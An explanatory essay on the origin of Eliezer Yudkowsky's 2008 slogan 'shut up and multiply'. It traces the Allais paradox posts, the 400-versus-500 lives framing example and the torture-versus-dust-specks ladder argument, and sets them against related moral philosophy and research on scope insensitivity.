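# The origin of Eliezer Yudkowsky's slogan "shut up and multiply"

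## The 2008 blog posts and the choice between saving 400 and 500 lives

"Shut up and multiply" is a slogan about moral decisions that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published in January 2008. It means that people who face a choice with lives at stake should work out which option does the most good, counting both the odds and the number of people helped, and then take it even when another option feels better.

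Yudkowsky was 28 at the time and worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research charity he had helped found in 2000. He was posting almost every day on Overcoming Bias, a group blog, hosted by Robin Hanson, about the mistakes people make in reasoning. In the foreword to the book of their debate from late 2008, Hanson appears as an economist and Yudkowsky as an AI theorist. Readers of the blog argued with its posts at length in the comments. Yudkowsky's posts and those comments later moved to LessWrong, a forum launched in 2009.

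The slogan grew out of an argument with these readers about gambling. On 19 January Yudkowsky published *The Allais Paradox*, on a well-known puzzle about bets. Many readers objected, so he wrote follow-ups on 20 and 21 January. On 22 January he published *Circular Altruism* (a LessWrong notice, *[SEQ RERUN] Circular Altruism*, confirms the date), in which he moved from money to lives and told his readers to shut up and multiply. He used the phrase again on 28 January in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*.

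### The Allais paradox

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $100 has an expected value of $50. Utility is a number representing how good or bad an outcome is. It isn't always proportional to money, since an extra $1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Expected utility is the same sum with utilities in place of dollars. In standard decision theory, a person with consistent preferences always acts as if choosing the option with the highest expected utility.

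Yudkowsky asked his readers to make two choices:

- 1A: $24,000 for certain. 1B: a 33/34 chance of $27,000 and a 1/34 chance of nothing.
- 2A: a 34% chance of $24,000, otherwise nothing. 2B: a 33% chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing.

He wrote that most people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. These preferences conflict because the second pair is the first pair with a 34% chance of getting to play. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, preferring 1A means that the utility of $24,000 is greater than 33/34 of the utility of $27,000. Multiplying both sides by 0.34 shows that 34% of the utility of $24,000 is greater than 33% of the utility of $27,000, which means preferring 2A. So no assignment of utilities allows someone to prefer both 1A and 2B, however little the extra $3,000 is worth to them.

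The French economist Maurice Allais had published the puzzle in 1953 with larger prizes. According to *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, the sure option was $1 million, and the alternative was a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Researchers have since found the pattern under many conditions, but it is not universal. One reader of *The Allais Paradox* cited an analysis of the experiments in which the most common pattern in 43% of them was to take the larger expected gain both times.

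Allais thought the experiment counted against the theory. The disputed rule is the independence axiom: if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, as long as the alternative outcome is the same in both cases. Yudkowsky defended the axiom with a story about a switch. At noon he rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends unless it shows 34 or less. At 12:05 the switch setting determines whether the player gets $24,000 (setting A) or the 33/34 chance of $27,000 (setting B). Before noon the player faces the second pair of options and pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the game continues after the roll, the player faces the first pair and pays another penny to move the switch back, ending up two cents poorer with the switch where it started. Decision theorists call someone who can be exploited this way a money pump.

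A commenter answered that a player who can see the second switch coming will leave the setting at A and keep the pennies. That is right, but the player can save the money only by acting against the stated preference for 2B, which is half of the pattern the commenter meant to defend. Other readers proposed adding a "utility of certainty" to the equation. In *Zut Allais!* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that utilities attach to outcomes, and a probability of 1 is not an outcome. He allowed that a warm feeling of reassurance is an outcome, and that people may pay for it if they like. Then he changed the stakes from $24,000 to 24,000 lives and asked whether the reader would sacrifice one life to throw the switch and another to throw it back.

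In the third post, *Allais Malaise* (2008), Yudkowsky narrowed his criticism to the combination of 1A with 2B, writing that neither choice is irrational on its own. In his view, someone who needs $24,000 for a lifesaving operation should take 1A and 2A, and someone with a million dollars in the bank should take 1B and 2B. This distinction matters for the example he published the next day.

### Four hundred lives for certain

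In "Circular Altruism" Yudkowsky supposed that a disease, a monster or a war is killing people, and that there are resources for only one of two plans. The first plan saves 400 lives for certain. The second saves 500 lives with 90% probability and nobody with 10% probability. He wrote that most people choose the first plan, and he called this foolish because the second saves an expected 450 lives (90% of 500).

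He then described the plans by how many people would die. Under the first, 100 people die for certain. Under the second, there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 500 people do. He wrote that a majority now choose the gamble. This change of choice, caused by describing the same options differently, is called a framing effect. Yudkowsky imagined indignant speeches against gambling with lives and against condemning 100 people to death, and he dismissed both. He told the reader that the decision "isn't about your feelings" and that those feelings count for nothing against a human life. The paragraph ends with "Just shut up and multiply."

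The second description originally contained an error. Early comments compare an expected 50 deaths with 400 certain deaths, so Yudkowsky had apparently carried the 400 over from the first description. An anonymous reader pointed out that the figure should be 100, and he corrected it. The two descriptions still match only if exactly 500 people are in danger, which the first one omits. A reader asked about that too.

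Yudkowsky cited no source in the post for either claim about what most people choose, and a later commenter who found the first one hard to believe asked for one. Two days before, he had used a similar example with money, also without a source. He wrote that people usually prefer a certain $400 to an 80% chance of $500 and a 20% chance of $300, but that people told to imagine themselves $500 richer would rather risk a 20% chance of losing $200 than accept a certain loss of $100.

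Yudkowsky probably modelled the choice on an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain 200. A separate group of 155 chose between the same programmes, described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group took the certain option.

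Both of those programmes save 200 people on average, so multiplying gives no reason to prefer either. The only fault Tversky and Kahneman could find was that preferences changed with the wording. Yudkowsky's gamble saves 50 more people on average than the safe plan, so the majority he describes would be inconsistent and would also give up 50 expected lives when it chose the safe plan. The 1981 percentages make it plausible that people would lean towards the certain 400, but they don't show that a majority would still do so at the loss of 50 expected lives. Because each wording went to different students, the experiment measured a difference between groups and did not show any one student choosing both ways.

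### Is it a mistake to take the 400?

Anyone who takes the certain 400 under one wording and the gamble under the other is inconsistent, because both wordings describe the same outcomes with the same probabilities. One reader explained the switch by reputation: the certain option is sure to make the rescuer look like a hero when it is described as saving 400 people, but like a villain when it is described as letting 100 die. People may well choose this way, but Yudkowsky was complaining about this focus on the rescuer.

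Taking the certain 400 under both wordings, however, is coherent by the standard of *Allais Malaise*, as is taking 1A and 2A. To call that choice foolish, Yudkowsky needed the further premise, given in a parenthesis, that lives saved "don't diminish in marginal utility". This means that the five-hundredth life saved is worth as much as the first.

The safe plan is better only if saving 500 people is less than 1.11 times as good as saving 400. On average, each of the last hundred lives would then have to be worth less than 45% as much as each of the first 400, which is a steep discount. Even if the value of a rescue grew only with the square root of the number saved, the gamble would still be slightly better.

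Yudkowsky defended the premise on 28 January in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*. He argued that the value of saving one life does not depend on how many other people are alive on the far side of the planet, so saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one. Most people would probably agree when it is put like that, but it is a moral claim and does not follow from any theorem about consistent preferences.

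Yudkowsky found a better argument two days later, in "Something to Protect". If your daughter is among the 500 and you don't know whether she would be one of the 400, the safe plan gives her an 80% chance of living and the gamble gives her 90%. As long as the 400 are in effect chosen at random, everyone in danger has the same odds, and all 500 would choose the gamble for their own sakes. This argument works without adding up lives across people. But it leaves out that under the gamble the deaths come all together. Someone who still prefers the safe plan has to explain why that is worse than the same number of deaths spread out.

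Several readers raised the case in which the 500 are the last people on Earth. A 10% chance of losing them all is then a 10% chance of human extinction, while 400 survivors could repopulate the planet about as well as 500. The safe plan seems right here, and an expected utility calculation can support it by counting extinction as an additional loss. The case shows that the parenthetical claim about marginal utility can't hold in every situation. Another reader replied that the example concerns just some group of 500, with other people living elsewhere. The claim is much more plausible in that setting.

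A commenter called GreedyAlgorithm argued that the gamble is the right answer given only the facts in the problem, though more facts might change it. His opponent replied that the problem then comes down to 4.5 being more than 4, which nobody had denied. This objection has some force, because the example is interesting only as a guide to real decisions, where the missing facts count. Another reader made the case more concrete. The last lifeboat on the Titanic can leave safely with 40 people, or it can take ten more, who would otherwise certainly die, at a 1 in 10 risk of sinking with everyone aboard. The proportions are the same as Yudkowsky's, but the reader found the gamble oddly more attractive when the ten extra people were standing on the deck.

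### Choices made once, and odds nobody knows

The most common objection was that expected value only matters in the long run. One reader would take the certain 400 if the choice came once and the gamble if it came repeatedly. The readers Lee and Silas had already made the same point about money in comments on *Allais Malaise*. Lee argued that a preference that would be silly over thousands of trials need not be silly in a single one.

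Repetition does change the risk. Over a hundred such emergencies, the safe plan saves 40,000 people and the gamble about 45,000. The chance that the gamble saves fewer people than the safe plan is less than one in a thousand, compared with one in ten for a single emergency. In the comments on *Zut Allais!*, GreedyAlgorithm answered that no event ever repeats exactly. A life contains many different one-time gambles, and he asked why thirty of those should be treated differently from thirty rounds of the same game. This is a good answer for anyone who expects to face many risks of similar size, since good and bad luck will tend to even out, but it is weaker for a choice so large that nothing later could make up for a loss.

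Yudkowsky returned to the point on 28 January in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*. He wrote that Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them on the evidence, "see no difference between the long-run answer and the short-run answer", and he called the long run a helpful aid to intuition. His case therefore depended on the axioms behind expected utility rather than on repetition, and the independence axiom applies to a single choice as much as to a thousand. Lee could reject that axiom, as Allais did, but then he would need another answer to the story of the switch. He could also keep the axiom and value each extra life less than the last, which brings back the 45% figure.

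Other readers doubted the 90%. One wrote that people are rarely told the odds outside a statistics class, and that it is hard to think of a real case in which anyone would trust "90%" as firmly as "for certain". Another noted that people habitually underestimate how difficult a task will be, so the true figure might be 60% or 12%. Yudkowsky had already answered this objection in the argument over money. He said that if you distrust the stated odds, you are solving a different problem, and the answer can be anything you want.

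That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it leaves considerable room for choosing the certain option in practice. The two plans save the same expected number of lives when the gamble has an 80% chance of success. A rescuer who hears "90%" from an optimistic planner and lowers it to 75% should, by the same multiplication, choose the certain 400. Many people who seem to prefer certainty for its own sake may be making a rough correction of this kind. This can't justify changing one's choice when the wording changes, because the doubt is the same under both descriptions.

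### The wording of the slogan

The phrase sounds like "shut up and calculate", a saying about quantum mechanics. The physicist David Mermin used that saying in *Physics Today* in April 1989 to sum up the Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional account of what the theory means. *Could Feynman Have Said This?* (Mermin, 2004) reports finding about a dozen web pages that credited the line to Richard Feynman, all without a source. Mermin suggested that he had been the first to use it about the foundations of quantum theory. He said it was inspired by his professors at Harvard, who used to tell him to stop asking what the theory meant and produce some results. He called the line "snide and mindlessly dismissive".

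Mermin was mocking an attitude he disliked, whereas Yudkowsky meant his version as advice. Yudkowsky also wanted people to set aside feelings of comfort and indignation, rather than the questions of meaning that physicists were told to drop.

In 2008, a critic in the comments on "Circular Altruism" quoted the slogan as "shut up and calculate", either connecting the two phrases or confusing them. This is evidence of how the slogan sounded to one reader, but not of where Yudkowsky got it. His two January posts mention neither Mermin nor the physicists' saying. The best guess is still that he echoed it deliberately, since the saying was widespread online by 2004 and he began a long series of posts on quantum mechanics in spring 2008.

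He may also have used the slogan before 22 January. It does not appear in his three posts on the Allais paradox or in his replies to readers under the second and third. The closest phrase in the posts is the advice in *Zut Allais!* to "multiply the utility of outcomes by their probability". The LessWrong page of *Allais Malaise* now has the subject label "Shut Up and Multiply", but the forum added it later. By 22 January, Yudkowsky had been writing and commenting on Overcoming Bias for more than a year, so one of the older threads could contain an earlier use.

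## The argument that ignoring numbers makes preferences circular

The choice between 400 and 500 lives compares lives with lives. In the second half of "Circular Altruism", Yudkowsky took up a harder comparison, between a terrible harm to one person and a trivial harm to an enormous number of people. He had first posed it in "Torture vs. Dust Specks", a post of 30 October 2007.

### One torture or 3^^^3 dust specks

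Yudkowsky chose a dust speck in the eye as the least bad thing that can happen to a person. It irritates the eye for a fraction of a second, until the person blinks it away. He then asked readers whether they would prefer that one person be horribly tortured for 50 years or that 3^^^3 people each get a dust speck in the eye. He wrote that he thought the answer was obvious, but he didn't say what it was.

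The number 3^^^3 is written in computer scientist Donald Knuth's arrow notation. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, which makes 3^^^3 a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Even a tower of four 3s equals a number with about 3.6 trillion digits.

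With so many people, even a tiny chance that a dust speck causes a car crash would mean countless deaths. Several readers raised this, and Yudkowsky answered that his description was meant to rule out side effects. This restriction makes his choice of torture harder to accept, since counting the crashes would push nearly everyone towards it.

Most readers chose the specks. Robin Hanson wrote that the obvious answer was torture, all else equal, and that he was pretty sure Yudkowsky thought so too. Yudkowsky confirmed this later in the thread. He attributed the popular answer mainly to scope insensitivity, the tendency to value a harm almost the same however many people it affects.

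Some readers replied that a dust speck's harm rounds down to zero, so multiplying it by any number still gives zero. This changes the example, because Yudkowsky had defined the speck as slightly bad. Anyone who can't see a speck as bad at all can substitute a stubbed toe and face the same problem.

### The ladder from torture to specks

In "Circular Altruism" Yudkowsky replaced 3^^^3 with a smaller number, a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol (10^100). He first compared torturing one person for 50 years with torturing a googol people for one second less, and presumed that everyone would choose to torture the one person. Next he compared a googol people tortured for 49.9999999 years with a googol times as many tortured for 49.9999998 years. Again, torturing the smaller group seems clearly better. Each further step slightly reduces each person's suffering and multiplies the number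 of victims by a googol. The last choice is between two dust specks each for one group and one speck each for a group a googol times larger, which contains a googolplex of people.

A googolplex is far larger than the ladder requires. Fifty years is about 1.58 billion seconds. Removing one second at a time, and adding 100 zeros to the number of victims each time, leads to about 10^(1.58 × 10^11) people, a number with 158 billion zeros. A googolplex has a googol zeros, enough for 10^98 such steps. Shortening the torture still leaves one second of it, which is far worse than a dust speck, so the ladder must also reduce the intensity of the pain. A million further steps, each making the pain very slightly milder, would add only 100 million zeros.

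The idea came from a commenter called Recovering irrationalist, who argued in the 2007 thread that torturing 10^1000 people for any length of time is worse than torturing one person for twice as long. Halving 50 years about 41 times brings it below a millisecond, so this version needs only 10^41,000 people. Yudkowsky replied that the argument was much stronger than the ones he would have given, and suggested using a googol.

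Someone who accepts every step prefers the torture of one person to the option below it, that option to the next, and so on down to the specks. If they also prefer the specks to the torture, their preferences are circular. Yudkowsky compared this to driving from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose, which may be fun but doesn't get the driver anywhere. The LessWrong wiki's summary, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Circular Altruism*, states that if policy A is better than policy B, B is better than C, and so on, then A should be better than Z.

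The usual argument against circular preferences is another money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and currently has C. They will pay a penny to exchange C for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C. They end up with C again, three cents poorer. As with the switch, someone who plans ahead can keep the pennies only by acting against a preference. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), constructs versions meant to work even on people who plan ahead.

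In the moral case, other people suffer the loss. An official with circular preferences could spend a relief budget on switching from one option to the next and leave the victims no better off. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky treated circular preferences as a symptom of moral incoherence more than of moral wrongness. That is fair, because a money pump gives a reason to change at least one of the preferences but doesn't show which one.

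### What the ladder assumes

The argument has three premises:

- At every step, the smaller group with the slightly worse harm is the better choice.
- A finite number of steps leads from the torture to the specks.
- Preference is transitive, so whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

Together they imply that one person's torture is better than a googolplex of specks. Anyone who chooses the specks therefore has to give up transitivity or reject at least one step. The second premise is hard to dispute once the ladder lowers intensity as well as duration.

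Someone can prefer the specks to the torture consistently by rejecting just one step of the argument. They could accept every trade down to a certain level of pain, then say that no number of milder pains is as bad. The argument proves only that three attractive beliefs can't all be true: that the specks are better, that every step is right, and that preference is transitive. Yudkowsky's wording allows for rejecting a step, since he accused readers of going in a circle only if they would also make the trades along the way.

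In a later LessWrong discussion, one reader admitted that the ladder argument exposed a contradiction in his preferences, but said he still preferred the specks to torture. He compared the argument to a proof that 2 + 2 = 5, in which a hidden mistake is more likely than a failure of arithmetic. This attitude is reasonable for a while, but critics still have to find the faulty step and make rejecting it believable.

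### Harms that add up to a limit

Larry D'Anna, another commenter, proposed that the total badness of specks has a ceiling. He illustrated this with the formula (5x − 1)/x, which approaches 5 as x grows. If the ceiling for specks is lower than the badness of one torture, no number of specks can outweigh it. The proposal is coherent because decision theory allows such ceilings, as Neel Krishnaswami pointed out. He added that an agent with unbounded utilities can also be exploited.

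A commenter named Unknown tested the argument with numbers under *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*. Suppose the badness of dust specks approaches a limit of 10 units as more people get one, and torturing one person for 50 years is 10,000 units bad. Torturing many people for 49 years must have a much higher limit, say 1,000,000, or it would be better to torture a trillion people for 49 years than one for 50. As the harm gets milder, the limit falls from 1,000,000 to 10, so somewhere it passes 10,000. Unknown imagined this happening between a stubbed toe that hurts for 3.28 seconds, with a limit of 10,000.0001, and one that hurts for 3.27 seconds, with a limit of 9,999.9999. Enough of the longer stubbings are then worse than the 50 years of torture, but no number of the shorter ones is.

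Unknown exaggerated in concluding that one of the 3.28-second stubbings must be "infinitely bad" because it takes the total past any that the shorter ones can reach. If the first stubbing counts for about 10 units and the total levels off smoothly, the total passes that limit at around the fifty-billionth person, whose toe adds only about four quadrillionths of a unit.

The same figures lead to a worse problem later in the sequence. Once a googol people are being tortured, the total is practically at its limit, and multiplying the victims by another googol adds almost nothing. Unknown put the limit for 48 years at 980,000, so taking one second off everyone's torture lowers that limit by about 0.0006 units. Someone who holds this view would therefore accept Yudkowsky's first step but reject his second, preferring to torture a googol times as many people if each were spared one second. Only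 a limit that the total approaches extremely slowly would avoid this.

A ceiling on total harm also makes a harm's importance depend on people whom the choice can't affect. Yudkowsky imagined a sealed box in the next galaxy containing a googol people who already have specks in their eyes. If the harm from specks adds up to a limit, how much a speck matters here depends on who is in the box. A defender could restart the count with each choice, but then the same billion specks would matter more if they came from a thousand small decisions than from one large one.

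### A difference between irritation and agony

Other readers said that specks and torture don't belong on the same scale. On this view, avoiding agony has lexical priority, meaning that no amount of irritation can outweigh any amount of agony. Ben Jones, a commenter, compared Yudkowsky's question to asking how many biscuits equal one steak.

Yudkowsky later added a link at the end of "Circular Altruism" to a reply by a commenter called Unknown. Unknown imagined a scale of pain with a boundary between 1,525,122 and 1,525,123 degrees, where no amount of pain below the boundary can add up to any pain above it. It would then be better for a trillion people to suffer 1,525,122 degrees for a trillion years than for one person to suffer 1,525,123 degrees for one year. People who add up harms also have a boundary, because some exact number of specks equals the torture, but theirs is harmless because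 one speck more or less makes only a tiny difference.

This is a strong reply to anyone who draws a sharp line by intensity alone. One reader suggested a line between bearable and unbearable suffering instead, since a pain just below a person's tolerance becomes unbearable if it goes on long enough. That answers the trillion-year case, but not one where each person suffers for ten minutes and the number of people grows.

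Others draw the line where a victim can no longer recover. This is more plausible, because decades of torture destroy a life in a way that a bad minute doesn't. But the chance of never recovering presumably falls only slightly each time the torture gets a little shorter. If the number of victims is multiplied by a googol at each step, the number of ruined lives keeps rising, so the line has to lie where the chance becomes exactly zero.

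Mitchell Porter, who defended the specks in several threads, replied that an unclear boundary doesn't refute a moral view, since someone can be sure about the extremes while still working out the middle. He also challenged Unknown to give the exact ratio between a speck and the torture. Unknown guessed that an average second of torture is as bad as 10,000 specks, and put the total at a little under 2 trillion. The correct product is about 16 trillion, but the error doesn't affect the argument. Porter was right that unclear cases alone prove little, but Unknown's objection was that any sharp line has an unacceptable consequence wherever it is drawn.

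Lexical priority also gives implausible answers about risk. A commenter in 2007 observed that most people would blink to keep a speck out of their eye, although blinking must raise their chance of being captured and tortured by more than 1 in 3^^^3. A reader replying to *infinite dust specks are worse than one torture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether anyone would choose ten years of annoying pain rather than a 10^-100 chance of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain, and hardly anyone would. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* Yudkowsky credited the computer scientist Peter Norvig with a similar point about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. If their First Law, against harming humans, had strict priority, some minute risk of harm would settle every decision and the other laws would never matter.

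These examples show that people don't give the avoidance of agony absolute priority in their own lives, but not that it is acceptable to subject one person to guaranteed torture for everyone else's comfort. Another commenter drew this distinction in 2007, objecting that talk of tiny individual risks hides the fact that somebody is sure to be tortured.

### A hundred slaps

Paul Gowder, a commenter who rejected utilitarianism, objected to adding harms across people. He wrote that slapping 100 people once each is a series of slaps, while slapping one person 100 times is a beating. He accepted that a speck every tenth of a second in one person's eye might eventually add up to a stubbed toe, but denied that specks in different people's eyes could.

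The two cases do differ, but the ladder doesn't require them to be equal. Unknown replied that nobody had called them equal, and that being able to say which is worse is enough. Each step trades a slightly worse harm for a slightly milder one with a googol times as many victims. Even if a hundred slaps to one person are a thousand times as bad as a hundred slaps spread across a hundred people, multiplying the number of victims by a googol more than makes up for the difference.

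To stop the ladder, Gowder would need to claim that harms to different people never add up to anything worse. A reader of *infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* said nearly this, arguing that suffering exists only within a conscious subject. A commenter had suggested one precise version of the idea in 2007, in which a situation is only as bad as the worst thing that happens to anyone in it. The specks are then better than the torture, and the preferences are not circular. But this view rejects the first step of the ladder, because it makes torturing a googol people for one second less than 50 years better than torturing one person for the full 50, which few people who choose the specks would accept.

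Another reader revived the slaps example by imagining that the same choice comes up 10^17 times in fifty years, with the specks going to the same 3^^^3 people each time. Choosing the specks every time spares 10^17 people from torture but blinds everyone else. Yudkowsky thought that if an action is bad when repeated, it should normally be bad once. Gowder's contrast is a good answer to this, because 10^17 specks in one eye are a different kind of injury from a single speck. The repeated case is therefore weaker evidence than the ladder, in which nobody at the bottom gets more than one speck.

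### The same chain in moral philosophy

Philosophers had been arguing for more than a decade about such chains, which they call spectrum arguments, though neither of Yudkowsky's posts mentions their work. Larry Temkin, in *A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity* (1996), and Stuart Rachels, in *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than* (1998), considered pains within a single life. Two years of excruciating torture seem better than a slightly milder pain that lasts several times as long. That seems better than a still milder and longer pain, and so on, until the chain ends in an immensely long life with nothing worse than mild discomfort. Yet almost anyone would choose the discomfort over the torture. Temkin and Rachels trusted all these judgements and questioned transitivity instead. Since only one person suffers in their examples, Gowder's point about separate people can't fully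 solve the problem.

Alastair Norcross reached a conclusion much closer to Yudkowsky's in *Comparing Harms* (1997). He kept transitivity, constructed a chain of harms from a premature death down to mild headaches, and accepted that enough headaches are worse than a death. He supported this by comparison with speed limits. A lower limit would save lives, but most people find a higher one acceptable for the sake of convenience. The comparison is useful against the claim that convenience can never outweigh a life. It is less useful for the torture case, because drivers share both the risk and the convenience, while the torture victim gets no benefit.

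In 2008 Alex Voorhoeve replied to Temkin and Rachels that people tend to ignore a respect in which two options are nearly alike and decide by one in which they differ greatly. When people compare neighbouring pains in the chain, they ignore the small drop in intensity and decide by duration, but when they compare the two ends, they decide by intensity. Voorhoeve concluded that preferences formed this way are too suspect to overturn transitivity. His explanation supports Yudkowsky's third premise but casts some doubt on the first, since the judgements about single steps are formed the same way. The doubt is smaller for Yudkowsky's ladder than for Temkin's, because Yudkowsky's factor of a googol leaves a large margin for error.

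In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Voorhoeve defended the compromise that smaller harms count against a larger one only if they are serious enough in comparison. Many of Yudkowsky's readers seem to have felt something like this. But someone who applies this view to two options at a time will accept every step of the ladder and still prefer the specks to the torture, which is the circle Yudkowsky described. Its defenders have to say that the right choice between two options can depend on what else is available.

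*Millian Superiorities* (2005), by Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz, proves a theorem about finite chains of harms in which no number of the mildest can outweigh one of the worst. If all the options can be ranked, the chain must contain two neighbouring harms where some number of the worse one outweighs any number of the milder one. Anyone who keeps transitivity and chooses the specks must therefore accept this consequence, which Unknown found with the toes. They can still reject the consequence in the reply that Yudkowsky linked, because the chain need not contain neighbouring harms where a single case of the worse one outweighs any number of the milder one.

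They could also deny that all the options can be ranked, and say that somewhere in the middle neither of two neighbouring options is better. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness in Spectrum Arguments* (2018), Toby Handfield and Rabinowicz found that this answer blocks the argument but has a serious drawback when the ends of the chain are as far apart as torture and specks. The failure of comparison then has to be so extreme that even an enormous increase in the number of victims doesn't settle which option is worse. On Yudkowsky's ladder, there would have to be two almost identical pains for which we couldn't say that a googol times as many people suffering the milder one is worse.

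## Why he trusted multiplication over other intuitions

The ladder from torture to specks shows that we must give up some common moral judgements, but not which ones. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the judgements based on adding up harms and give up the feeling that one torture is worse than any number of specks. He tried to justify this choice in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (28 January 2008), a reply to Paul Gowder.

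### Gowder's challenge

Gowder had pointed out that utilitarianism depends on intuition just as much as the choice of specks over torture does. In his view, Yudkowsky had argued that the two intuitions conflict but had given no reason to prefer the utilitarian one. In the comments on "Circular Altruism", Gowder asked where moral principles come from if intuitions about cases are not a reliable guide. He found the threat of money pumps contrived, because nobody gets exploited that way in real life. He also thought that some judgements about cases are beyond argument. He wrote that we are more certain that slavery and genocide are evil than we could be of the premises of any argument to the contrary.

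Yudkowsky conceded that moral arguments rest on intuitions, writing that in morality "there is nothing else to argue from". He used "intuition" for the building blocks of all reasoning, including even the rule that lets us infer Q from "P" and "if P then Q". We keep that rule because it still seems right after we have formalised it and checked its consequences. He wrote that a mind without intuitions would be a rock, while someone who kept every intuition about particular cases and refused to build on the more general ones would run in circles. He called using some intuitions to correct others "renormalizing intuition".

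Many moral philosophers work similarly. *Introduction*, part of an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes the usual method, called reflective equilibrium, as balancing intuitions about specific cases against general theoretical considerations. Under this method, a firm judgement about a case can also count against a principle, so Yudkowsky still needed a reason to side with the principle. Gowder's examples suggest that a few judgements about cases are safe, but he later counted it as moral progress to have learned that Aristotle was wrong to think some people were naturally suited to slavery.

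Yudkowsky justified his trust in multiplication by separating intuitions about what our goals should be from intuitions about how to achieve them. He thought the former were open to argument but the latter were far worse, as the research on framing shows. This distinction helps his case in the example of 400 and 500 lives, where people change plans when the wording changes. It helps less in the example of torture and dust specks, where people disagree about which outcome is worse, which is a question about goals rather than how to achieve them.

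### Seven meanings of "utilitarianism"

Yudkowsky complained that Gowder hadn't said what he meant by "utilitarianism". He listed seven claims that the word might stand for and gave his opinion of each:

1. Good consequences strictly determine which actions are right. He was unsure about the phrasing.
2. Praiseworthy actions depend on justifiable expectations of good consequences. He guessed that this was true, but found it self-centred, because people shouldn't worry about being praiseworthy.
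3. Consequences count in proportion to their probability, so a 50% chance of something bad counts exactly half as much as the certainty of it. He accepted this.
4. Virtuous actions always correspond to maximising expected utility under some utility function. He rejected this.
5. Two harmful events are worse than one. He accepted this.
6. Two separate occurrences of a harm, to different people, are exactly twice as bad as one. He accepted this.
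7. If harm A is much worse than harm B, there is still some tiny probability of A that is preferable to the certainty of B. He accepted this.

The dispute with his readers was mostly about the sixth claim, the only one that makes total harm proportional to the number of victims. Almost everyone accepts the fifth, and a reader who thought the harm from specks levels off could also accept the seventh.

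His rejection of the fourth claim is puzzling, and he didn't explain it. One reader asked what he was multiplying, if not a function of the consequences, and said he was at least acting as if he believed the claim. Yudkowsky may have been objecting to the word "virtuous", since someone can act from good character and still miscalculate. The same reader thought that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem ruled out any consistent way of combining different people's preferences. But the theorem concerns methods that use only each person's ranking of the options, while the sixth claim compares the size of harms to different people.

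### Evidence that feelings ignore numbers

Yudkowsky cited research on scope insensitivity to show that moral feelings handle quantity badly. He wrote that people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. The location is wrong, as the figure appears to come from a survey of four western US states that the economists Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard published in 1993. Yudkowsky had described the survey correctly in a May 2007 post, directly after a study of polluted lakes in Ontario, so he probably mixed up the two. The later book version of *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* still has the mistake.

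The 28% is also weaker evidence than it looks. A household that would give $50 to protect one wilderness area would need $2,850 to pay proportionally for 57, and it might reasonably care more about the first area protected than the last. Yudkowsky's next example, for which he named no source, is that people pay the same to save 50,000 lives as 5,000. That is harder to justify, but people's budgets still limit what they can pay.

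A better test asks people to judge how someone else's money should be spent. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), by David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues, describes a study that asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Respondents required the same grant to save about eleven times as many people because more were in danger.

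The worst case of scope insensitivity Yudkowsky cited was a study in which people gave much more to save one sick child than to save eight. He quoted it from Slovic's article *Numbed by Numbers* (2007), in a passage that doesn't name the researchers, the Israeli psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, who published two papers on the subject in 2005. Participants read about either one child or a group of eight who needed expensive treatment to survive. The treatment cost the same in both versions, 1.5 million shekels or about $300,000. Kogut and Ritov also found that people felt the most distress over a single child with a name and a picture, which fits Yudkowsky's explanation that attention to one child arouses more emotion than attention spread over eight.

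Later results have been mixed. *Compassion Fade* (Daniel Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) found that sympathy and donations could decline as soon as a second child was added. But *Revisiting the Impact of Singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues) repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with about 2,000 Americans and found no special willingness to help a single identified child. Yudkowsky's "worst case" is therefore less certain than it seemed in 2008, but the general finding that feelings don't grow in proportion to numbers doesn't depend on it.

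A reader could still object that ignoring numbers is a mistake only if numbers ought to matter, which is the point in dispute. Kogut and Ritov's second paper answers this well. People who saw both appeals and had to choose favored the group over the single child, reversing the earlier preference. The participants seem to have thought that eight children mattered more than one, and to have overlooked this when they saw only one appeal. We can call that a mistake without relying on utilitarianism. The same answer doesn't work for torture and specks, because Yudkowsky's readers saw both options and most still chose the specks.

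### From saving more lives to adding them up

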